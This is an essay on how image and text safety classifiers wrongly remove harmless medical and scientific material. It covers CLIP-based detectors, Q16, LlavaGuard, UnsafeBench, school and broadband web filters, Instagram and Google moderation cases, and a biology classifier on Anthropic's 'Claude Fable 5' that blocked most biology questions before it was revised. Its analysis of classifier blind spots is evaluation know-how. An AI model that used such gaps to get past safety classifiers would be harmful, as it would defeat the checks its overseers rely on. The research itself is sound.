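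In GCC, CLIP-classifier flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men. Many of the flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Some of the GCC flags may be defensible, since Leu and colleagues suggest that Google's lenient collection method let in more pictures that resemble sexual content. But the collection method can't easily explain the gap between women and men.

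Leu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the result. CLIP-classifier usually responded to faces, especially women's. In one picture, the map highlighted a woman's face although the man beside her was wearing much less. NSFW-CNN often flagged hands and people eating, while CLIP-distance flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. CLIP-distance flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children. Many of the children flagged by the three classifiers were babies in nappies or without clothes.

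Medical teaching pictures often show bare skin, hands and infants, so these classifiers would probably flag them more often than ordinary photographs. This is an inference, because neither set of pictures of people is a medical collection. Detectors of sexual content are less likely to flag pictures of glassware or circuit boards, which are at greater risk from classifiers that define unsafe content more broadly.

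### Gas masks, ticks and syringes

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced a safety classifier called Q16. It is named after the sixteenth question in a standard questionnaire for dataset builders, which asks whether any of the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. Q16 detects what they call inappropriate images, which include violence, insults and disturbing objects as well as nudity.

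They started from a public collection of 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. They treated the 962 pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 with a rating above 3.5 as acceptable. They then searched for two vectors, z₋ for inappropriate and z₊ for acceptable, that best separated the two groups. CLIP itself stayed unchanged. For an image x, the probability that it is inappropriate is

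p(x) = exp(s(x, z₋)) / [exp(s(x, z₋)) + exp(s(x, z₊))]

where s is the same cosine similarity as in the CLIP score. The image counts as inappropriate if it is closer to z₋ than to z₊.

In tests on pictures held back from training, the best version was right 96.3% of the time, but Schramowski and colleagues left out the 1,267 pictures with middling ratings. Most people would probably consider a centrifuge or a tissue slide morally neutral, so the test omitted the range where science pictures are likely to fall.

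For their audit of ImageNet, Schramowski and colleagues retrained the vectors using only the worst-rated pictures (below 1.5) as examples of inappropriate content. Q16 still flagged 40,501 of 1,331,167 images, or 3.0%. The most frequently flagged classes were gas masks (797 images), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). Q16 also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders.

ImageNet's classes average 1,331 images each. If the gas mask and tick classes are about that size, Q16 flagged roughly 60% of the gas mask images and 40% of the tick images. Gas masks are protective equipment, and ticks matter in medicine because they spread disease. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that such pictures may be perfectly suitable for training a model to recognise objects. They give no counts for laboratory glassware or medical instruments.

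In OpenImages, a collection of everyday photographs, Q16 flagged 43,395 of 1,743,042 images, or 2.5%. Automatic captions for the flagged pictures often mentioned guns, blood and wounds, and the pictures included human skulls, skeletons, and dead mice and birds. Some of these subjects are also common in anatomy and biology teaching. Q16 also flagged a picture of American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison, which human annotators had labelled "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face" but had not reported as a concern.

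Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing images just because Q16 flags them. They designed Q16 to help people document a dataset, with a human checking the results. For example, some flagged pictures had captions that mentioned zombies, and those pictures included both costumes and real injuries.

A newer classifier flagged fewer ImageNet images. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) trained vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, to judge an image against a written safety policy. The model rates each image safe or unsafe, assigns it one of nine hazard categories and gives a short explanation. It linked about 105,000 ImageNet images to a hazard category but rated only 20,000 of them unsafe, or 1.5% of the dataset.

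The weapons and substance abuse category accounted for more than half of the unsafe ratings. LlavaGuard linked 36,000 images to this category and rated 11,000 of them (31%) unsafe. Of the roughly 13,000 images it linked to nudity, it rated only 654 (5%) unsafe. Helff and colleagues looked through the flagged images and concluded that LlavaGuard could distinguish harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones, while Q16 had failed to do so.

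The number of images rated unsafe again depends on the subject matter. ImageNet has classes for rifles, assault rifles and tanks. In COCO, which shows mostly household and street scenes, LlavaGuard rated about 1,800 of 287,000 images unsafe, or 0.6%.

Helff and colleagues then removed the 20,000 unsafe images from ImageNet and trained a standard image-recognition network on what was left. Overall accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.2% for a network trained on the full set. But the filter had removed up to 55% of the images in certain classes, such as assault rifles, army tanks, missiles and syringes. In the ten most heavily filtered classes, average accuracy fell from 53.6% to 46.9%.

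That fall is uncertain, because the error ranges of the two figures (±3.5 and ±4.8 points) overlap. Even a real fall would lower the overall score by less than 0.07 points.

The removal of syringe images is the most direct evidence here that a hazard filter can reduce the number of pictures of a medical subject. Helff and colleagues do not say how many of the removed images showed drug use, which their policy forbids, and how many were ordinary medical pictures. Many were probably harmless, since syringes are common medical instruments, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

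### When the category includes ordinary medicine

A classifier sometimes removes medical pictures because it is instructed to. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight classifiers on 11 categories of unsafe image, taken from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. The category "Public and Personal Health" covers the treatment, prevention, diagnosis and transmission of disease, and Qu and colleagues added examples that include vaccination, hygiene and therapy.

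OpenAI wrote that policy to limit what people could create with its image generator. The same category is a coarse filter for training data because it covers much of what a model needs to learn about medicine.

To build the benchmark, Qu and colleagues searched LAION-5B and a website of AI-generated pictures with 158 phrases describing unsafe content. Three of them labelled the results by hand. After discarding images they could not judge, they had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

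They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high only if both are high. These are some of the results for real and AI-generated images together:

| Category | Q16 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | not tested | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Shocking | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
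| Illegal activity | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Health | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Hate | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Qu and colleagues used three general-purpose vision-language models, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, as classifiers. They counted an image as flagged if the model refused to answer, so a refusal to discuss a harmless picture would count as a false positive.

A higher score usually means a better filter, but in the Health row it partly measures how reliably a classifier flags pictures of treatment and disease. A developer who chose by average score would therefore favor classifiers that remove medical material. The labels were slightly narrower than the definition, though, since Qu and colleagues marked 490 of the 769 images in this category as safe.

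F1 also doesn't show how many harmless images a classifier flags, because different mixtures of errors can give the same score. Qu and colleagues publish false positive rates only for Hate, where Q16 flagged 16.6% of the safe images and GPT-4V flagged 42.5%. But GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images, compared with 30.6% for Q16.

These rates are much higher than those in the audit by Leu and colleagues, probably in part because of the choice of pictures. Qu and colleagues found even their safe images by searching for unsafe content, so many of them were borderline. Their examples of hateful symbols include the skull and crossbones, which is also the warning sign on containers of toxic chemicals. A rate from such a collection would be too high for holiday photographs but may be a better guide to science pictures that resemble a hazard.

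### Written exemptions for education and medicine

A vision-language model makes it possible to exempt such pictures in writing. LlavaGuard's policy has two lists for every category, one of things an image should not contain and one of things it can contain. The second list is where education and medicine come in:

- Under nudity, the policy allows educational content about the human body and guidance on sexual health.
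- Under weapons and substance abuse, it allows weapons in a legal and safe setting, and facts about the effects and chemical composition of legal drugs.
- The same category allows general educational material about how substances are manufactured, provided that it omits detailed instructions.

A developer can move an item from one list to the other without retraining the model, so the same classifier could be used with different policies for a hospital's image collection and a children's website.

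The lists sometimes conflict. The nudity rule forbids any visible nipple or genitals but permits educational content on the human body, and the policy does not state which takes precedence. A photograph that teaches doctors to recognise breast cancer falls under both. A picture of a laboratory preparing a controlled drug for research is also hard to classify, because the policy forbids content about producing illegal substances and an image seldom shows whether the laboratory has a licence.

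Helff and colleagues tested whether their models follow changes in the policy. They took images that people had labelled unsafe, declared the whole category in question permitted, and checked whether the rating changed to safe. The share of correct answers on these images is the policy exception rate, or PER. They published it only in combination with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe images:

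PES = 2 × PER × accuracy / (PER + accuracy)

Solving this for PER gives about 89% for the larger LlavaGuard model, 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17% for ImageGuard, another image safety classifier. LlavaGuard clearly responds to its instructions, whereas ImageGuard mostly repeats the judgement it learned in training.

A classifier can have a high PER and still miss most unsafe images. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a classifier from Meta, scored 100% by the same calculation because it rated almost everything safe, but it caught only 0.56% of the unsafe images.

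The test is also much easier than applying the exemptions for education and medicine. Once the policy permits all weapons, the model only has to recognise that a picture belongs to the weapons category. To apply the written exemptions, it must distinguish a museum display from a threat, or a vaccination from drug abuse, while the category is still restricted. Helff and colleagues did not report how well it does this. The removal of syringe pictures from ImageNet gives some reason to doubt that it can, since the policy LlavaGuard used for that audit already exempted legal drugs and medical information.

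The other results are encouraging but indirect. The published accuracy figures imply that the larger LlavaGuard model wrongly flagged about 10% of the test items that it should have rated safe. The test set is difficult, with many pictures related to a hazard. In a separate check, people agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings on a mixture of real and AI-generated images. Because they were reviewing the model's ratings, they may have been more inclined to agree.

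Qu and colleagues found that instructions also affect how well general-purpose models classify images. When they asked GPT-4V only whether an image was safe or unsafe, its overall F1 was 0.61. Including the definition of the category raised this to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition and use theirs raised it to 0.71. Better instructions can therefore improve a filter, but if the definition includes vaccination, they will also help the filter find and remove vaccination pictures.

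Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to classify 1,000 images with GPT-4V. At that rate, a billion images would cost $20 million. The smallest LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per image on one graphics processor, or about 21,000 processor-hours for a billion images. Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 processor-hours to build MONET, mostly to write new captions. At LlavaGuard's speed, checking the 121 million images that entered their safety filter would have added roughly 2,500 processor-hours.

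### Removing an image if any classifier flags it

For MONET, Aubin and colleagues removed an image if any classifier flagged it, a common rule among researchers. Qu and colleagues report that researchers often pair Q16 with NudeNet, a nudity detector, because Q16 doesn't cover sexual content.

If a filter flags every picture that any of its classifiers flags, its false positive rate is at least the highest of their individual rates and at most the sum of those rates. Adding a more accurate classifier therefore can't undo the false positives of a poor one. Had Leu and colleagues combined their three classifiers this way, they would have flagged between 7.5% and 12.8% of the GCC pictures. The lower figure applies if the other two flag only pictures that CLIP-classifier also flags, and the higher one if no two classifiers flag the same picture.

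In the examples Aubin and colleagues describe, the images just beyond the threshold for Bumble, a classifier released by the dating company of that name, were mostly mildly unsafe or even safe, and the nudity in them typically appeared in sculptures and paintings. The classifier Falcon also rejected many images that were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe. Anatomical drawings and plaster models of the body resemble nude paintings and sculptures, so the filter may have removed some of them too, although Aubin and colleagues do not mention any.

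They also checked the filter, but only for harmful images it had missed. They took a small set of NSFW images, inspected the 100 images left in the collection that were most similar to it, and found nothing harmful. Checking for harmless images removed by mistake would mean sampling the rejected images and counting the harmless ones by subject.

The same project also lost scientific material when it removed near-copies, a step unrelated to safety. Two bar charts with different titles and data received a similarity score of 0.92 because they used the same template. The threshold for deletion was 0.75. Aubin and colleagues call such deletions counterproductive because a generator could have learned to write text from these pictures. The loss could matter more for a model that must read graphs.

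### Designing a test by subject

None of these tests shows how often a classifier flags harmless pictures of chemistry, surgery or engineering. A direct test would need harmless images sorted by subject, such as laboratory benches, micrographs, gel images, skin conditions, operations, anatomical drawings, pharmacy shelves, chemical warning labels and mechanical drawings of firearms. Pictures of ordinary kitchens and workshops would be useful for comparison because they contain similar shapes without the scientific setting.

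The images should come from the web with their original alt-text, because textbook pictures are cleaner and better labelled than most images a filter processes. At least two specialists in the relevant field should independently judge whether each image is harmless, since UnsafeBench reports only moderate agreement even among its small team. The specialists should record the reason for each judgement, so that a developer with a stricter policy can leave out the doubtful cases.

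A thousand images per subject would be enough to find large differences. If a classifier flagged 20 of them, the true rate would probably lie between about 1% and 3%. If it flagged two out of only 100, the range would be roughly 0% to 7%, too wide to tell a minor loss from a serious one. Twenty subjects would require 20,000 images, fewer than Leu and colleagues used in their three sets combined. The smallest LlavaGuard model could process them in 25 minutes, so nearly all the effort would go into collecting and labelling them.

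The test must also include hazardous images, because a classifier that flags nothing has a perfect false positive rate. Leu and colleagues did not measure missed hazards, partly because of the ethical problems of downloading and keeping such material. Qu and colleagues share their labelled images with researchers on request, and those images would cover the common categories. With both harmless and hazardous images, the tester could adjust each classifier to catch the same share of hazards and compare how many harmless pictures it flags. The test should also cover combinations of classifiers, since developers use classifiers together.

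To test written exemptions, a researcher could run LlavaGuard twice on the same images, once with the list of permitted content and once without it. Comparing the results would show how many more harmless pictures LlavaGuard accepts because of the exemptions, and how many more hazardous ones. The test would be harder if it included pairs of similar pictures, such as a nurse giving an injection and a person injecting heroin.

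The main result should be a table of false positive rates with one row per subject and one column per classifier. A developer could then estimate how many harmless pictures of a subject a classifier would remove from a corpus by multiplying the classifier's rate for that subject by the number of such pictures in the corpus.

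## What filters in everyday use have blocked

The best-designed test of filters in everyday use concerns web pages and dates from 2002. Two years earlier, the US Congress had passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which required schools and libraries to install software against pornography if they wanted certain federal funds. The Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), a health charity, paid for a study of how much health information this software also blocked. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues published the results as *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*

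They imitated teenagers searching the web, with 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography. They sorted the 3,987 results by content into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. Then they tested seven filtering products, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three settings each. These are the average results:

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
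|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

By these averages, switching from the least restrictive setting to the moderate one blocked about 90 more health sites and 15 more pornographic ones among the search results. Switching from the moderate setting to the most restrictive one blocked about 470 more health sites but only about five more pornographic ones.

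The setting mattered much more than the choice of product. At the least restrictive setting, the products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites. But they still blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up for some search terms, such as "condoms" and "gay", so the loss in one subject was much larger than the average.

The least restrictive setting targeted only pornography. The stricter settings presumably covered more kinds of content. If so, much of the extra blocking came from broader rules rather than worse detection.

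KFF had an interest in the result because it published sexual health information online and wanted to know how much of it filters kept from students, according to Government Technology, a magazine for public officials. In *See No Evil* (2002), the foundation nevertheless concluded that filters could block pornography without seriously impeding access to health information, provided that nobody used the most restrictive settings.

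The percentages come from products more than 20 years old, so they are a poor guide to filters today. The general trade-off is more likely to still hold, because a detector that already catches most of its target can gain little from a stricter setting.

### Later evidence about web filters

More recent evidence comes mainly from complaints and network records. British internet providers have filtered adult content since 2011. *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* (Killock, Cowburn and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,881 requests to unblock websites that people had sent through a tool run by the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for free expression online. More than 1,300 succeeded, including 98 for counselling, support and mental health sites. A keyword search of the group's database of blocked sites found another 112 counselling and mental health sites that providers may have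 blocked by mistake.

A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a filter is accurate. In 2015, a government-backed working group reported that no website owner had used the official complaints channel to report a wrongful block. Killock and colleagues suspect that most owners did not know a filter could affect them. Many of those who contacted the Open Rights Group had found out by accident.

In American schools, software companies sort websites into categories and each district decides which categories to block. The news organisation The Markup asked 26 districts in 14 states for records of what they had blocked. Its report *Schools Were Just Supposed to Block Porn* (2024) found that some students could not open Wikipedia, sex education pages or suicide prevention resources. Some districts blocked sites that their own software had labelled "education". The sample was not random, as the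 reporters began with the 15 districts that had banned the most books (The Markup, *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools*, 2024). Political blocking was probably more common in those districts than elsewhere.

WIRED's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* similarly found that filters in Albuquerque's public schools blocked material on subjects students were studying in class. The finding is based on the schools' network logs from January 2022 to August 2023.

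In a survey reported by CalMatters (2025), about 70% of teachers and students said web filters got in the way of assignments. This is the share of people affected and doesn't show how often filters blocked pages, since a student who met one blocked page in a year could answer the same way as one who met them daily.

### Medical pictures mistaken for sexual ones

Evidence about pictures consists mostly of individual cases. A well-documented case proves that a filter wrongly blocked a certain kind of picture, but it can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the similar pictures the filter allowed.

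In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to teach people the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with an explanation under each, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2020-004-IG-UA*. Five showed uncovered nipples. Automated systems at Facebook, which owned Instagram, removed the post under the company's rule against adult nudity and sexual activity.

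The rule already had an exception for breast cancer awareness. Facebook restored the post after the Oversight Board, a body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, chose to examine the case. The Board ruled in *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA* that the exception had covered the post all along.

This is a real example of the problem with written exemptions, because Facebook's policy permitted the picture but the software that enforced the policy did not recognise that the exception applied. The picture itself contained the information the software needed, in its title and the text under each photograph. *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, by Meta (formerly Facebook), records that the Board recommended better automated detection of images with text on them, to help posts like this one. A training filter that judges only the visual scene could make the same mistake with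 a labelled clinical plate.

The Brazilian research centre InternetLab told the Oversight Board that the removal was not an isolated incident. *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* (Monteiro, Martins and colleagues, 2021) also criticised the policy itself, which removes nudity by default and allows few exceptions.

Two cases at Google had worse consequences. In Houston, a father photographed an infection on his toddler's genitals at a paediatrician's request. His Android phone automatically copied the photographs to Google Photos, and Google disabled his account. A father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times called Mark, had much the same experience. The newspaper reported both cases in August 2022, and the AI Incident Database has a copy of the article.

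Google's system scanned for child sexual abuse images. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the company reported both men to the authorities, and police investigated and cleared them. Mark sent Google a document showing that the police had found "no crime committed", but Google refused to restore his account. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* notes that the other father's appeal had also failed by the time of the article.

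Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). The number of errors is unknown. Two wrongly accused parents went to a journalist, but most people would have strong reasons to keep such an accusation private, so having only two known errors doesn't show that the system is accurate.

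### A snack packet mistaken for a gun

On 20 October 2025, a weapons detector at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, mistook a student's empty crisp packet for a weapon. The student had finished the crisps after football practice and put the packet in his pocket. Minutes later, he told The Baltimore Banner, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only the packet.

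The alert came from Omnilert, a system that scans footage from the school district's cameras for guns. A company spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student had held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The district's security staff had checked and cancelled the alert, but the school's principal did not know this, and the police became involved.

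The incident is relevant to filtering science pictures because cordless drills and glue guns look far more like firearms than a crisp packet does. However, it did not involve educational material, and a surveillance system differs from a training filter. Omnilert must identify small, moving objects in poor light, and a missed gun could lead to deaths, so a school may accept more false alarms than a dataset builder would. The system also monitors more than 7,000 cameras, so even a tiny error rate would produce occasional false alarms.

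### Biology questions that AI products refused

The closest parallel to a coarse science filter is one that the AI company Anthropic placed on a finished model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Its classifiers check requests to the model and pass any that they flag to a less capable one. At launch, they blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose this deliberately because its tests suggested that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. An Anthropic manager told Fortune (2026) at the time that the company knew it would block some harmless requests.

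Anthropic also argues that harmful and beneficial biology can be very hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the microbe the vaccine is meant to stop. The classifier therefore blocks a band of requests that are very probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin.

A small test from the launch period, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how wide that margin was. It used 120 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects:

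| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

One of the test's key findings, that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, could easily be chance, because there were only 15 questions in each subject. The contrast with mathematics is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The test also used the first 15 questions on each subject's list instead of a random selection, and its results apply only to the classifier as it was at the time.

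On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a revised classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the requests that the new version stopped blocking are harmless, at least about 85% of the old version's biology blocks were false positives.

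Most of the restored questions concern everyday health and education, such as how to interpret a laboratory result. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, confirms that research questions in the life sciences still go to other models. By then Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in a programme that gives vetted scientists a version with looser safeguards, and it expected to open the programme to more soon.

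Narrower filters also make such mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, has classifiers aimed only at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* advises users to be careful with biology. It also warns that strings of code, such as the identifiers programmers use to track changes, can resemble attempts to disguise a request and trigger the classifiers.

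OpenAI has a similar arrangement for approved institutions, and acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that the company's parental controls also blocked some harmless questions about anatomy homework and online security. Most of these errors occurred when a question contained a word associated with a forbidden category, even if its purpose was clearly educational.

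All of these filters act on requests to a finished model, and most of the evidence concerns text, so it does not show what fraction of biology pictures a training filter would remove. But a leading developer, worried about biological weapons, chose a filter broad enough to block requests about school biology, which makes a similar choice for training images more plausible.

### Appeals and deletions before the crawl

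People affected by these filters could discover the error. The Instagram user saw that the post was gone, and Fable 5's users complained until Anthropic narrowed the classifier. But when a developer drops a picture from a training corpus, it stays on its original web page, so its owner notices nothing. A future user of the model may find that it can't recognise a piece of equipment, but would have no way to trace this to a filter.

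Blocks in AI products can also go unnoticed. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code passed a question to the weaker model, it recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so anyone testing Fable 5 had to search the log to find out which model had answered.

The right to complain doesn't guarantee a remedy, as the Google cases show. In Britain, 294 of the 1,072 reports that the Open Rights Group's tool sent to providers in 2018 went missing, and broadband customers had no formal way to appeal. But a platform can correct an error quickly once it accepts the complaint. Anthropic replaced its classifier within about two months without having to retrain Fable 5. Correcting a training filter takes more work, because the developer must recover the removed images and then train the model on them.

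Platforms can also reduce the supply of pictures before any developer starts filtering. Instagram, for example, deleted a picture that its owner had published. If a platform removes such a picture before a crawler arrives, the crawler can't collect it from that page, and restoring it later helps only if the crawler returns. School and broadband filters don't have this effect, since they stop readers from opening a page but leave it online for crawlers. Google's two cases shouldn't have reduced the supply either, because they involved private photographs that no public crawl should contain.

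An audit that starts with crawled images can't detect this earlier loss. In a hypothetical example, if platforms deleted 10% of one kind of clinical photograph before the crawl and a hazard filter then removed 20% of the rest, only 72% of the original photographs would reach the model, but the audit would show a pass rate of 80%.

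## What happened to image generators trained on filtered pictures

Researchers test how a filter affects an image generator by training one copy on a full set of pictures and another on the pictures left after filtering, then comparing their outputs. Published comparisons cover filters that remove images of sexual content, violence, weapons and children.

### DALL·E 2 and the choice to favour recall

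In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. It wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. For each category, it trained a classifier on a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep. People then labelled more images to improve each classifier. Labelling the images it had flagged, most of them harmless, reduced its false positives. People also labelled images that resembled unsafe ones it tended to miss.

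Even after this work, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later, but that removing something the model has already learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of those images did not break its content policy. In a dataset of 300 million images, 5% would be 15 million.

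OpenAI tested the filters on GLIDE, an earlier generator. It trained two copies with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered. The filtered copy produced less explicit and violent content, as intended, but it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered copy had drawn more men than women for the same prompt, but by a smaller margin.

The filters used only the images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could compare how often certain words appeared before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. OpenAI suspected two causes. The dataset may have shown women in more sexualised settings, in which case even a perfect detector would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. Filters could disproportionately remove pictures of childbirth or skin disease for the same two reasons.

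The word count took only a few minutes. OpenAI names a handful of the words it checked, such as "parent" and "kid", and none of the words it names is scientific.

### Giving the surviving images more weight

OpenAI tried to correct the imbalance by making some of the surviving images count for more during training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal samples of both. The weight of an image x is the odds that it came from the unfiltered dataset:

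w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 for "unfiltered", the odds are 0.8/0.2, so the image counts four times. Kinds of images that the filter made rarer get high weights because they are more common in the unfiltered dataset than in the filtered one.

OpenAI illustrates this with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. A model trained on the remaining 50 cats and 25 dogs would probably draw too many cats. Counting each dog twice as much as each cat restores the balance. The formula gives the same two-to-one ratio. Cats were 1/2 of the original dataset and are 2/3 of what is left, so their weight is 0.75. Dogs were 1/2 and are now 1/3, so their weight is 1.5.

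In general, if the filter keeps a share K of the whole dataset and a share k of one subject, an ideal classifier gives that subject's images a weight of K/k. This table uses an invented subject with 10,000 pictures, in a dataset where the filter keeps 95% of all images:

| Pictures of the subject that survive | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.19 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 950 | 9,500 |
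| 0 | undefined | 0 |

If the filter removes every picture of a subject, no pictures are left to weight, and the formula would require dividing by zero. The model also has no examples of the subject to learn from. This happened with the generator mentioned earlier, which was trained without any pictures of people.

The middle row is almost as bad, although its total looks perfect. Ten pictures that each count 950 times still show only ten views of the subject, and the model may memorise them. Giving a picture a very large weight has much the same effect as adding copies of it. OpenAI found that earlier versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly, and all of these images had many near-copies in the dataset.

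Weighting worked well for the words OpenAI reported. Both "woman" and "man" returned to within about 1% of their original frequency, and after further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. But OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier that would recognise only broad categories, because a powerful one might have learned to copy the filter. A classifier that simple might not distinguish gel images from other grey rectangles, and would then give them no extra weight. A word can also return to its original frequency even though the images it describes have changed. If the filter removed photographs of operations but kept portraits of surgeons, extra weight on the portraits would make the word "surgery" as frequent as before, but the photographs of operations would still be missing.

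For its next generator, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the kinds most important to remove, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. OpenAI does not say how many images it recovered or whether any were medical.

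The same document describes a new detector of sexual content that OpenAI built to check the generator's finished pictures. The first version caught 88.9% of the unsafe images in one test set and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the safe ones. After OpenAI adjusted the training settings and corrected many of the labels, the detector caught 88.1% and wrongly flagged 10.4%. Better training may therefore let a developer with a poor detector keep many more harmless pictures without letting through many more unsafe ones.

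### People in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI used a classifier from LAION to filter adult content out of the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users quickly noticed that they had to work harder to get good pictures of people. But buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes looked much better than in the previous version, which the company credited to its new dataset.

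The classifier scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the developers used a threshold of 0.1 for version 2.0, which they called conservative, and 0.98 for version 2.1. A threshold of 0.1 removes even images rated slightly likely to be unsafe, while 0.98 removes only those rated almost certain to be.

The developers made version 2.1 by continuing to train the 2.0 model on the more loosely filtered data. The basic version was trained for 220,000 additional steps after the original 1.4 million, or about 16% more. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, and "fantastic images of people", while the new filter still removed adult content.

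This is weaker evidence than the GLIDE comparison. Version 2.1 had extra training as well as a looser filter, so the filter change may not account for all of the improvement. The announcement was also promotional and gave no measurements. But it does support OpenAI's view that a developer can restore missing material later, at least if the developer has kept the pictures. Someone must also notice that they are missing. Far fewer users ask a generator for a chromatography column than for a portrait, so a similar gap in images of laboratory equipment could have lasted much longer.

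### What a children filter did to playgrounds

Creţu and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a broad filter removes and how that changes the model. They tested their child detectors on samples from two image collections. CC3M has about 2.3 million varied web images with carefully cleaned captions, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million images in which software found a human face.

The detector with the highest recall on the CC3M sample found 93.9% of the pictures of children but flagged 35.0% of the pictures without children. On LAION-Face, a different detector had the highest recall, finding 92.4% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagging 13.3% of those without.

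Raising recall by the last few points produced many more false positives. On the CC3M sample, a vision-language model that saw only the image found 87.9% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the other pictures. Adding the captions raised recall by six points and more than tripled the false positive rate. In a sample of about 10,000 images, that meant finding roughly 100 more pictures of children and wrongly flagging about 2,000 more of the others.

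Crude word matching caused part of the problem. The program searched captions for 556 words and phrases related to children and counted matches inside longer words, so "brat" matched "celebration". A chemistry filter built this way would match "toxin" in "antitoxin" and might discard a picture of a medicine.

They filtered both collections with the CC3M detector because the best detector for LAION-Face required too much computation to run on so many images. Even with the CC3M detector, filtering took nine days on eight powerful graphics processors. At the same speed, a billion images would take about 50,000 processor-hours, more than twice the figure for the smallest LlavaGuard model.

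The filter removed 27.2% of the images in CC3M, but only about 7% of the dataset's images show children, so roughly three-quarters of the removed images had no child in them. Nearly all the removed images that did show children were ordinary and harmless. The filter also removed 26.7% of LAION-Face.

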